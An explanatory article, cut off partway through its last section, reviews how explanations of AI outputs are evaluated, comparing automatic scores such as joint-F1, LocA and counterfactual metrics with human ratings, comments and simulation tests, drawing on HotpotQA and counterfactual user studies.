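# What Human Studies Show About AI Explanations That Automatic Scores Miss, and When to Trust Ratings

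## How explanations of AI decisions are judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Most current systems are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can simply read a reason off those numbers. Researchers therefore build methods that produce an explanation, meaning anything that people see as an account of the output. A doctor may want one before acting on a suggested diagnosis, and a developer may want one to find out why a program keeps failing on the same sort of input.

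In most published work, researchers judge an explanation by a computed score, without showing the explanation to any users. Studies of whether these scores track anything that matters to users have drawn on ratings, written comments, interviews and tests of what people can do when given an explanation.

### Four kinds of explanation

Highlighting marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that labels the sentence "I like this movie" as positive. A highlight on "like" would be an explanation of that label. On an image, the highlight is a heatmap, with warm colours over the pixels that mattered. The highlighting method gives every word or pixel an importance score, which researchers call a feature attribution.

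Selected supporting facts are a suitable form of explanation for systems that answer questions from a text. For example, if someone asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, the system might answer 900,000 square kilometres and show two sentences from its source articles, one placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and one giving the desert's size. A reader can check the answer by putting the two together.

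A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If a bank's model turns down a loan, for example, a counterfactual might say that the model would have approved it had the applicant's income been 4,000 euros higher. One refusal usually has many true counterfactuals (asking for a smaller loan might have worked too), so a method that generates them also needs a way to select which one to show.

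Written reasons are sentences that the system generates. In another example from Schuff and colleagues, a program must decide whether "a man is touching a truck" follows from a description of a man leaning over a pickup. It answers yes and adds that leaning over a truck implies touching it. The reason is slightly dubious but reads smoothly. Large language models now write much longer, step-by-step reasons, known as chain of thought. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, counts chain of thought among the methods of explanation.

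### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers mostly sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do, a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users while they do their real work. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose, the researcher measures the diagnoses doctors make with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. These studies take time, and experts are expensive. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that the expense usually leads teams to run user studies only once a system has reached a late prototype. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared three types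 of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals and rules) among the intended users. Several earlier studies with clinicians had each covered only one type.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Lay participants are easier to find than doctors and cost less, so researchers can recruit more of them. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand when they are short of time. However, results from lay people on a toy task may not apply in a hospital ward.

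Functionally grounded evaluation measures a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it mentions, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown the property to be a good stand-in. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. Much of the later literature used stand-ins without the experiments. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe the link between one very popular family of scores and human understanding as largely untested.

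### Scores that need no users

A proxy score is a number that researchers compute without asking users and take to stand for the quality of an explanation. One common recipe compares the explanation with a gold explanation, which human annotators have marked as correct in advance. For supporting facts the usual score is F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the system's chosen sentences that the annotators also chose, with recall (R), the share of the annotators' sentences that the system found:

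F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Schuff and colleagues show a real system's answer to the Ghanzi question, which comes from a test set called HotpotQA. The system picked the sentence that places the town in the Kalahari, missed the one that gives the desert's size, and included an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi. Precision and recall are both one half, so F1 is 0.5. F1 would also be 0.5 if the system had picked the sentence with the desert's size instead of the one with the town's location, but a reader would then have seen where the figure came from.

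Researchers often score written explanations with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words an explanation shares with a reference text written by a human. A good explanation that uses different words can score badly.

Other scores test whether an explanation identifies the features the model relied on. In a removal test, the researcher deletes or alters the features that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and records how far its prediction falls. The fall should be steep if the explanation found the features that mattered. Researchers can also build artificial data with a planted decisive feature and measure how much of the explanation's highlighting lands on it. Baer and colleagues point out that removal results depend on how the features are altered, and that a model that does well on artificial data may still rely on something other than the planted feature. The two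 approaches can also disagree about the same explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Removal tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Some papers call this correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Schuff and colleagues argue briefly against treating faithfulness and plausibility as two ends of one scale.

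An explanation of an AI system is faithful if it accurately describes how the system works, and plausible if it convinces the user. Suppose an explanation of system A is both, and A is then replaced with system B, which makes its decisions differently. If the explanation isn't changed, it is as plausible as before because the user sees the same words, but it is no longer faithful because it describes A. A single score cannot capture both properties, since faithfulness can change while plausibility stays the same.

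The argument implies that a rater who sees only the input, the output and the explanation cannot notice the swap, and so cannot rate faithfulness, however careful the rater is. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with heatmaps over a picture that a model has labelled as a bird. If the heatmap highlights the wrong part of the picture, the model may have relied on that part, or it may have relied on the bird and the explanation method failed. A heatmap that highlights the bird is no more trustworthy, since a bad method can produce a sensible heatmap for a bad model.

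Annotators usually mark the sentences that make up a gold explanation without reference to any particular model. If model A is replaced with model B and the explanation is kept, its F1 score against the gold explanation stays the same. A fully automatic score can therefore still measure agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model.

A removal test is an imperfect automatic score, but it runs the model, so it can detect a difference that raters have no way to see. Automatic scores are also fast and repeatable: a developer can score ten thousand explanations overnight, change the method and score them again the next day. Human ratings are less consistent. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, and they warn that developers who inspect a few examples of their own work tend to find what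 they hoped to find. However, automatic scores have no agreed standard. In the same review, they gathered metrics from 362 publications and could reduce them only to 41 groups, which leaves a researcher plenty of room to pick a flattering one.

### Asking people and testing them

A human rating is a person's judgement on a fixed scale. Participants read a statement such as "this explanation helped me understand the decision" and choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer takes seconds, and crowdworkers will give hundreds of them for a modest sum. Researchers can average and compare the resulting numbers, but participants don't give reasons for their answers. In a simpler variant, people see two explanations side by side and pick the better one.

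Free-text feedback supplies some of the reasons for participants' judgments. It lets them raise complaints that the researcher's rating scales don't cover. Adding a comment box to a survey is easy, but reading the comments, labeling them and grouping the labels into themes is slow. Some participants leave the box empty, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common a problem is.

In an interview, the researcher can follow up on answers to learn more. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Researchers use both methods to learn how people use an explanation and what their mental model is, meaning their working idea of how the system reaches its outputs. Each can take about an hour per person, plus transcription and analysis, so samples are usually small. Baer and colleagues recommend these methods because a participant who describes the AI's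 rule wrongly may have misunderstood it or may just be unable to put it into words, and one written question cannot settle which.

Tests of what people can do with an explanation score their answers against a correct one. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the AI's output, whether or not that output is true. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the AI to give a different one. These tests take more work to design than a rating scale and usually need practice rounds. They can also mislead, because someone who predicts that an image classifier will answer "bird" may have recognized the bird in the image without using the heatmap.

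A study can combine a test with a search for reasons. In *CoAX* (2026), participants had two sessions of ten trials each. In each trial, they predicted the AI's output without an explanation, predicted it again with one in most conditions, and then saw the AI's output. The researchers coded participants' reasoning and merged similar cases into a set of strategies. The percentage of correct predictions alone would have shown whether an explanation helped, but not how people used it.

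### Reliability and validity

Any of these measures can go wrong in two ways. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Removal tests can be perfectly reliable, giving the same figure on every run, and still be invalid as a measure of whether users understand anything. Three statistics come up again and again:

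- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and gives the extent to which two measures rise and fall together. Zero means no such pattern. Researchers use it to check a proxy score against human ratings.
- Cronbach's alpha shows whether several questions that are supposed to measure one quality get consistent answers. For k questions it equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − the sum of the questions' variances / the variance of the total score), and values near 1 mean high consistency.
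- Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa matters because raters of explanations are often generous, which inflates their raw agreement. Two raters who each call 90% of explanations "good" would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, which looks excellent, kappa is only 0.5.

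Alpha and kappa measure reliability and can't establish validity. Ten questions about "understanding" may get consistent answers because all ten measure how much people liked the layout. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, very few studies of how people use computers test whether a question measures the quality it names. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, another review, found that researchers mostly measure satisfaction and usefulness by asking users, but that some measure understanding of an explanation by having people predict or recall what it contained, or answer questions about it. Two papers can therefore both report that an explanation improved "understanding" when they measured different things.

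### How often researchers study users, and how well

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of academic papers with a librarian's help and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. They read those and found that 128 included a human study, or 0.7% of the total. This is surely an undercount, since the search missed any user study that the abstract did not mention in one of the expected phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

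Narrower surveys give higher figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The model's answers matched the researchers' own reading in 88% of a sample of 25. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five involved users. For the main conferences, a figure between a tenth and a fifth is therefore more believable than 0.7%. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed 97 core papers with human evaluations from a five-year span, so the evidence is limited relative to the size of the field but not negligible.

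The quality of the human studies is a bigger worry. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some studies relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors. In many papers, the evaluation was only a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable, or a comparison with an alternative that had obvious flaws such as grammatical errors.

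In *Position*, which calls for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 explainable-AI papers that included user studies. They report that most of the studies fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, and comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also poorly represented real users and settings.

Human ratings are least trustworthy when a study lacks comparison groups. The natural baseline is a group that sees the AI's answer with no explanation. Without it, a researcher cannot tell how much the explanation helped people beyond the answer itself. Another useful comparison is a group that sees a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no useful information, such as "the system chose this option because its calculation favoured it". If participants rate that sentence about as highly as the real explanation,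 they were mostly responding to being given a reason at all. A study with no placebo group would have reported the real explanation's high rating as a success.

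## Question answering: leaderboard scores, user ratings and comments

The public leaderboard for HotpotQA, the source of the Ghanzi question, ranks dozens of systems that answered the same questions and explained their answers in the same format. This makes it a good place to check whether a better score means a better explanation. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowdworkers to rate the output of ten leaderboard systems and five artificial ones, and found that most automatic scores were only loosely related to the ratings. The ratings have weaknesses too, and some of the more striking results are based on very few people's answers.

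### The task and the leaderboard score

For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers wrote about 113,000 questions, each meant to require two Wikipedia articles. One question is about the earlier band of a member of Mother Love Bone. A system has to find in one article that the member was the singer Andrew Wood, and in another that Wood had also sung for Malfunkshun. The crowdworkers marked the sentences they used to reach each answer, and those sentences serve as the gold explanation.

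In the version of the task that Schuff and colleagues studied, a system receives text from ten articles, eight of which are distractors. It must return an answer and the sentences that support it. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which multiplies the precision and recall of the answer (counted in words) by those of the supporting facts (counted in sentences):

joint precision = answer precision × fact precision

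joint recall = answer recall × fact recall

joint-F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

A system's place on the leaderboard depends on its average score over all the questions. In the Ghanzi example, the answer's precision and recall are both 1, so joint-F1 equals the F1 for the facts, 0.5. If the answer shares no words with the gold answer, joint-F1 is zero, however good the explanation is.

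Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, object to both results. The Ghanzi explanation gets half credit even though it omits the sentence that contains the answer. If a system instead picks the wrong desert, gives that desert's area and shows the sentence it took the figure from, a reader could spot the mistake at once. Yet that explanation gets no credit, because the gold facts only explain the right answer.

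The gold facts are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to at least three more crowdworkers each, and scored the original worker's response against the closest new one. The original workers reached a joint-F1 of 82.55%, and matched both the answer and the facts exactly on only 52.3% of the questions. Workers agreed less about the facts than about the answers. A person who does the task well can therefore lose points for choosing slightly different sentences.

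Competition on the HotpotQA leaderboard seems to have slowed. In a June 2025 copy of the site, the top system was from August 2023. But researchers still use the questions, and *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on 500 of them.

### Checking where the answer appears

Schuff, Adel and Vu proposed a score that needs no gold explanation, the answer-location score or LocA. It measures how often a system's answers appear in the facts that the system chose to show:

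LocA = I / (A + O)

LocA is I / (A + O), where A is the total number of answers, I is the number that appear inside the chosen facts, and O is the number that appear outside them. If a system answers three questions, with two answers inside the facts it chose and one only in a sentence it left out, its LocA is 2 / (3 + 1), or 0.5. This is lower than the plain proportion of two thirds because the formula adds a penalty for an answer that the reader cannot find. A system with every answer inside its chosen facts gets 1.

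The same paper introduced a removal test called FARM. The researcher deletes the facts the system selected, starting with the one it ranked most relevant, and counts how many answers change. The score is lower if answers also change when the researcher deletes facts the system did not select.

To compare these scores with joint-F1, Schuff, Adel and Vu ran a study with 40 people. Each participant saw 25 questions with the answers and explanations of one system, or with the gold annotations, and judged whether each answer was correct. A standard system had the highest joint-F1 of the three systems (52.5%, against 50.7% and 49.7%), but participants were worst at judging its answers and accepted its wrong answers most often. LocA and FARM both ranked it last. Joint-F1 ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse of the order a user would want, although two unrelated rankings of three systems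 come out exactly reversed one time in six. The study tested how well people could use an explanation, rather than whether they liked it.

Newer scores apply similar checks to written explanations. One in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) gives full marks if the answer appears in both the first and the last 200 characters, and half marks if it appears in only one. The paper presents this as a measure of structure rather than correctness, which is fair, since an explanation can state its answer twice without supporting it.

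### Fifteen systems, five raters each

For the larger study, Schuff and colleagues got permission to use the output of 24 leaderboard systems and selected ten, nine of which held places between third and 65th. They also built five artificial systems from the gold annotations:

- gold answers with gold facts
- gold answers with random facts
- random answers with gold facts
- random answers with random facts
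- gold answers with every sentence from the ten articles, about 41 sentences on average, where the gold explanation has two or three

Each crowdworker saw the output of only one system, and each system had five raters. Each rater worked through 25 questions from a pool of 100. For each question, they marked the system's answer as correct or incorrect, then rated the explanation from 1 to 7 on utility (how much it helped them decide whether the answer was correct) and consistency (how much it helped them understand how the system had reached the answer). The researchers also recorded the time per question. At the end, raters reported their mental effort, filled in a four-statement usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and could leave a comment.

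The artificial systems are the most informative part of the design. Random facts are close to a placebo. Raters gave gold answers an average of 2.4 for utility and 2.3 for consistency when paired with random facts, and 6.2 and 6.1 when paired with gold facts. They were clearly not giving high marks just because they saw some sentences.

Random answers with gold facts got 5.4 for utility, because the facts helped people see that the answer was wrong, and 2.1 for consistency, because the facts didn't show where the answer had come from. This system has a joint-F1 of 0.02, and one that gives gold answers with random facts has a joint-F1 of zero, so the leaderboard score hardly distinguishes an explanation that exposes errors from one that does nothing.

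Even so, a high consistency rating is not evidence of faithfulness. Raters gave the gold system 6.1 out of 7 for helping them understand how the model came up with its answers, but crowdworkers, not a model, had written the answers and picked the facts. The ratings can therefore only have measured plausibility.

### How closely the scores followed the ratings

Schuff and colleagues compared scores with ratings using Kendall's tau, a correlation for rankings. Tau is the number of item pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Joint-F1 had a moderate correlation with consistency, but most correlations between scores and ratings were under 0.5.

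Among the nine real systems with a full set of leaderboard scores, a developer who chose by joint-F1 would have done fairly well on usability but no better than chance on utility. Going by the published averages, the system with the higher joint-F1 had higher usability in 25 of the 36 pairs, lower usability in five and equal usability in six. It had higher utility in 10 pairs, lower utility in 16 and equal utility in 10.

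However, the utility result partly reflects how the raters used the scale. Seven of the nine systems had average utility ratings between 6.1 and 6.3 out of 7. With five raters each, differences that small mean very little, and no automatic score could be expected to predict them. When nearly every working system gets a six, the ratings can separate good explanations from useless ones, but not from slightly better ones.

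Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one hidden factor. A measure's loading is its correlation with the factor. They chose four factors because four of the 14 methods for estimating the number gave that result, more than gave any other.

| Factor | Automatic scores (loading) | Human measures (loading) |
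|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four answer scores (0.97 to 0.98) | Answer correctness (0.80) |
| 2 | Four supporting-fact scores (0.82 to 0.97), joint exact match (0.58), joint-F1 (0.55) | None |
| 3 | Joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53) | Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), utility (0.63), completion time (0.24) |
| 4 | Number of words (0.95), number of facts (0.95) | None |

The first factor supports using automatic scores, because comparing a system's answers with gold answers gives a good idea of how often people will judge those answers correct. A developer who only needs that estimate has little reason to pay for ratings.

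There is no such match for explanations. The supporting-fact scores form a separate group with no human ratings, so agreeing with the annotators' choice of sentences is different from satisfying a reader. Schuff and colleagues seem to make too much of joint-F1 also landing in this group. Joint-F1 is computed from joint precision and joint recall, which both landed with the human ratings, and its own loading on the second factor is a moderate 0.55, so it probably belongs partly to both groups. The third factor also puts utility and consistency together, although people can rate the two very differently, as they did for the random answers with gold facts.

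LocA was grouped with the human ratings even though the study seems to have computed it incorrectly. S2G-large got a LocA of 0.12, about the same as random answers, but an answer-F1 of 0.80 and a fact-F1 of 0.88. Gold answers nearly always lie inside gold facts, so a system that gets most answers right and shows most of the gold facts can hardly have most of its answers outside those facts. Schuff and colleagues didn't have the positions of the answers, so they searched for matching text, and differences in capital letters or punctuation may have caused the search to miss matches. The raters saw nothing wrong with S2G-large. They ranked it third among the real systems for usability and gave it 6.1 for consistency. A developer with both the ratings and the LocA score would have had good reason to check the score for a bug.

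### The same check on written explanations

Earlier studies had found only weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings of written explanations. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, studied explanations of answers about images. Averaged over three datasets, the best of ten automatic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events make others more or less likely. Scores that use a language model to compare meanings, such as BLEURT, did better than scores that count shared words, such as BLEU, but the best of the 11 scores tested had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings.

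In the same study, the two human ratings, clarity and informativeness, had a correlation of 0.82. Clear explanations may tend to be informative, or raters may have formed one general impression and given it twice, in which case the second question added little.

BLEURT was also among the scores that followed human ratings best in *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which tested explanations of why a post is hateful. Chatbot ratings have come closer to human ratings. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), the chatbot rated explanations directly, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.64 and 0.89, with the weaker results on hate speech. A chatbot can therefore rate explanations cheaply, but if it is given only what a human rater sees, it is no better able to judge faithfulness than the human rater.

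Researchers still introduce scores without this kind of check. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) introduces seven scores that measure how much an explanation reads like a connected account of causes, and lists the lack of large-scale human assessment among its limitations. Other researchers add a small human study to their automatic scores. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people ranked explanations of fact-checks on five criteria, including helpfulness and coverage.

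### Gold explanations in ninth place

The gold system has a perfect joint-F1 of 1 but did not come first on usability, so joint-F1 does not measure what users want. Schuff and colleagues write that gold came eighth, but it is ninth in both their ranking and the average ratings. Seven real systems scored higher, and so did the gold answers shown with every sentence from the articles. Gold scored 83.3, the same as a system called IRC.

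Surprisingly, people apparently found the all-sentences version more usable, even though it mixed the two or three relevant sentences with about 40 others. Schuff and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants' needs differed from those the designers of HotpotQA had assumed.

The all-sentences version scored 85.8 for usability, 2.5 points above gold, but that lead is too small to show that it was more usable. There were only five raters, and the average changes by 0.83 points when one of them moves one step on one of the four usability statements, so three such steps would account for the whole gap. In the ratings people gave after every question, gold scored higher for both consistency (6.1 against 5.0) and utility (6.2 against 5.6). People also spent less time per question with gold, 41 seconds against 75. The full set of sentences runs to more than 900 words, too many to read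 in 75 seconds, so those raters must have skimmed.

The gap between gold and the best real system, FE2H on ALBERT, which scored 97.5, is bigger, but one harsh rater out of five could produce even that. Raters of the same material differed a lot. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.42 for answer correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted people's opinions, not clean annotations, so disagreement is part of what they meant to record. This is reasonable if there are enough raters for individual differences to average out. They found that the correlations hardly change with 20 questions in the pool instead of 100, which shows that they had enough questions but not whether they had enough raters.

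### Goodhart's law and the leaderboard

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The same thing could happen on a leaderboard. At first, teams build systems in various ways, and the ones that find better evidence tend to have a higher joint-F1. Once joint-F1 decides who wins, teams keep any change that raises it. Some of those changes help readers, but others only make the system better at copying the annotators' habits, such as whether they usually marked the sentence that introduces a person. As changes that only copy these habits accumulate, joint-F1 becomes a less reliable measure of the explanation's quality.

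Schuff and colleagues looked for this in the HotpotQA submissions. They calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and each human rating for systems submitted within a 12-month window, then moved the window forward through three years of submissions. The correlations began moderately positive and then fell, in some cases below zero.

The pattern fits Goodhart's law, but ten systems are too few to establish it. They are spread over three years, so an average window contains only three or four, and one unusual system can change the sign of the correlation. Correlations also shrink when items are nearly equal on one of the measures, and new entries tend to have very similar scores as a leaderboard matures, so joint-F1 might be as valid as ever. The Goodhart explanation also fits less well with the result for FE2H on ALBERT, which had both the highest joint-F1 and the highest usability of the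 ten.

A better test would need many more systems from each year and a second score that no team had been trying to raise, such as a repaired version of LocA. If joint-F1's link to the ratings weakened over the years but LocA's did not, the closeness of the top systems' scores would be a less likely cause of the weakening.

### Three comments from participants

Schuff and colleagues quote three of the voluntary comments as illustrations. They did not run a thematic analysis, so the comments show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

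One participant wrote, "I see why the model thought it", but added that the explanation gave no useful information "in reality". Schuff and colleagues take the word "thought" as a hint that users see the system as something like a person. None of the ratings measured this, so they suggest adding a questionnaire about it to later studies. The evidence is thin, because people say that a chess program "thinks" without believing anything about its mind. The rest of the comment may be more useful, because it shows that the participant could follow how the model reached its answer and still had no use for the explanation. Separate ratings for consistency and utility can record that difference, but not what was missing. Researchers could ask anyone who gives high consistency and low utility ratings what they would have needed in order to decide.

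The second participant had a question about two players and complained that "there is only a correct answer for one player". The form only let participants mark an answer as correct or incorrect, so they had to choose one even when the answer was incomplete. Answer-F1 gives partial credit for shared words, but it gives the same credit to an incomplete answer and a badly worded one. Schuff and colleagues suggest a new score for how well the meaning of the answer matches the question. A simpler version might check whether the answer covers each person or thing the question asks about. Either score would still need to be tested against ratings on new examples. The rating form could also include a "partly correct" option.

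The third comment explains how one participant rated answers. The system had explained its answer with facts about other fights, and the participant wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." This participant rated an answer "incorrect" whether the facts contradicted it or just didn't support it. The ratings alone could not reveal this because both kinds of answer received the same rating.

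Other raters evidently did the opposite and accepted answers by default. People who saw gold answers with random facts marked most of those answers as correct, although the facts gave no evidence for them. Some may have already known the answers, and others probably accepted whatever sounded right. Two people can therefore give opposite ratings to the same answer with the same useless explanation, and the difference will look like noise. Schuff and colleagues suggest rewording the question. The obvious change is to add a third option, "I can't tell from this explanation", which would separate doubt from disagreement. Researchers can also estimate each rater's default statistically and correct for it.

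### Ranking systems without a single score

Schuff and colleagues recommend that leaderboards stop ranking by one number. Averaging several scores is no real solution, because somebody then has to decide how many points of usability make up for a point of utility. They propose ranking by Pareto fronts instead. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Take four invented systems:

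| System | Utility | Usability | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 70 | 1 |
| B | 5.5 | 90 | 1 |
| C | 5.0 | 85 | 2 |
| D | 4.5 | 60 | 3 |

A has the best utility and B has the best usability, so neither is better than the other on both measures, and they share first place. B is better than C on both measures, so C is not on the first front. To find the second front, the researcher removes A and B and repeats the comparison. C is better than D on both measures, so C is second and D is third.

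Ranking systems without weighting the measures produces many ties. When Schuff and colleagues ranked their 15 systems on six human measures (usability, mental effort, utility, consistency, answer correctness and completion time), eight systems tied for first place. Ranking by the automatic scores split the same systems into seven fronts, with gold alone in the first.

One of the eight joint winners was the system that gave random answers with gold facts, which had a usability score of 20.8 out of 100. It reached the first front because people could reject its answers quickly and with little effort, and no other system was at least as good on both time and effort. Another winner was IRC, 63rd on the official leaderboard, which Schuff and colleagues say combines strengths that systems on the lower fronts lack. But on the published averages, the HGN system equalled IRC on utility and beat it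 on the other five measures. IRC must have stayed on the first front because of a difference in utility too small to show after rounding to one decimal place.

Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that using too many measures for too few systems will put every system on the same front, and that a team could reach the first front by doing well on a single measure. A minimum standard for answer accuracy would have excluded the random answers, and counting very small differences between ratings as ties would have moved IRC down.

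## Counterfactual explanations: seven metrics against 167 raters

HotpotQA's designers could score systems against sentences that people had marked, but counterfactuals rarely have a gold explanation, because many different changes would flip the same prediction. Researchers instead score properties such as how few features change, assuming that users want small changes. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) called for experiments on how such scores relate to what users find good. Only 21% of the 100 studies of counterfactual methods they surveyed had involved users.

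Liedeker and colleagues (2026) tested seven common metrics in an experiment of this kind and found little consistent relation between the metrics and people's ratings. Their results are good evidence against relying on any one of these metrics in every domain, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that the metrics miss what people value, because the study was small and its five questions may have measured only one thing.

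### A mushroom and seven metrics

One of the three datasets describes mushrooms. The version that UCI, a public archive of datasets, hosts has 8,124 records with 22 features each, such as odour and habitat, and a label of edible or poisonous. Suppose a model classifies a mushroom as poisonous. A counterfactual for it might look like this invented example:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
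| Odour | foul | none |
| Spore print colour | chocolate | brown |
| All other features | unchanged | unchanged |
| Prediction | poisonous | edible |

*Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) also used a table of original and modified values to show people mushroom counterfactuals.

Sparsity is the number of features that change, which is 2 here. Proximity is the total distance between the two versions, added up over the features:

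proximity = Σ |original value − new value|

To calculate proximity, a researcher has to turn the words into numbers. The usual way is to give every possible value its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't. Changing the odour from foul to none turns a 1 into a 0 in one column and a 0 into a 1 in another, a distance of 2. The colour change adds 2 more, so proximity is 4. With this coding, proximity is always twice sparsity for features of this type, so the two metrics contain the same information.

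Both metrics give a change the same weight whichever feature it affects. The change from chocolate to brown therefore counts as much as the loss of a foul smell, even though odour alone nearly determines whether a mushroom in this dataset is poisonous. A rule that calls every mushroom poisonous unless it smells of almond, anise or nothing is right for 98.5% of the records.

The other five metrics use the model or its training data:

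- **Closeness** is the average distance from the counterfactual to the five most similar records in the training data. A low value means that the altered mushroom resembles ones in the data.
- **Diversity** is how unrelated the changed features are, averaged over every pair of them. It is low if knowing one feature makes it easy to guess the other.
- **Oracle score** multiplies the probability that the model gives to the new class by the probability that a second, separately trained model gives to it. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72.
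- **Trust score** is the distance to the nearest records of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest records of the new class. If those distances are 6 and 4, the score is 1.5. Despite the name, it does not involve anyone's trust.
- **Completeness** starts from the five features that mattered most to the original prediction, according to a feature attribution method called SHAP. It is the share of their importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changes.

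### The ratings and the correlations

Liedeker and colleagues used one method to generate 85 counterfactuals, with 25 to 30 from each dataset. The other two datasets cover heart disease and obesity, and the obesity model chooses among seven classes instead of two. The 167 participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and answered five questions about each explanation they saw, including whether it was plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of answers, so a typical participant rated about a dozen. The researchers also combined the five answers into an overall quality score.

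Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. The trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in quality, and with 85 items the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.49.

The correlations differed considerably between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and overall quality (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

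Diversity is on both lists with opposite signs, and the two relations roughly cancel in the combined data, where its correlation is almost zero. The reversal is probably not just chance, because even the weakest values in the two reported ranges, −0.38 and 0.37, are further apart than chance would usually produce in samples of about 28 items. However, a striking reversal is easier to find among dozens of correlations.

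Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the difference between datasets. The difference may also arise because a single feature is nearly enough to tell whether a mushroom is poisonous, so further changes look unnecessary, while a person's obesity level depends on several features together. Either way, tuning a method to score well on diversity might please users in one domain and annoy them in the other.

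Which explanations users appear to have preferred depends on how the researchers coded the answers. The response scale ran from 1, "definitely yes", to 4, "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which follows only if they reversed the scale before the analysis. Otherwise, the same correlations would mean that people liked mushroom explanations with more changes. The researchers interpret the obesity results as a preference for richer explanations, which also assumes a reversed scale and suggests that they did reverse it. Anyone building on these preferences should still check the coding in the data. The coding doesn't affect the size of the correlations or the change of sign between datasets.

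### Combining the metrics

Metrics that fail one at a time might still work together. Seven metrics can form 127 different combinations, counting each metric alone and all seven at once. Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from every combination, using five types of statistical model. They trained each model on four-fifths of a dataset's counterfactuals, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every counterfactual had been in a test set. The measure of success was R-squared:

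R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors / sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)
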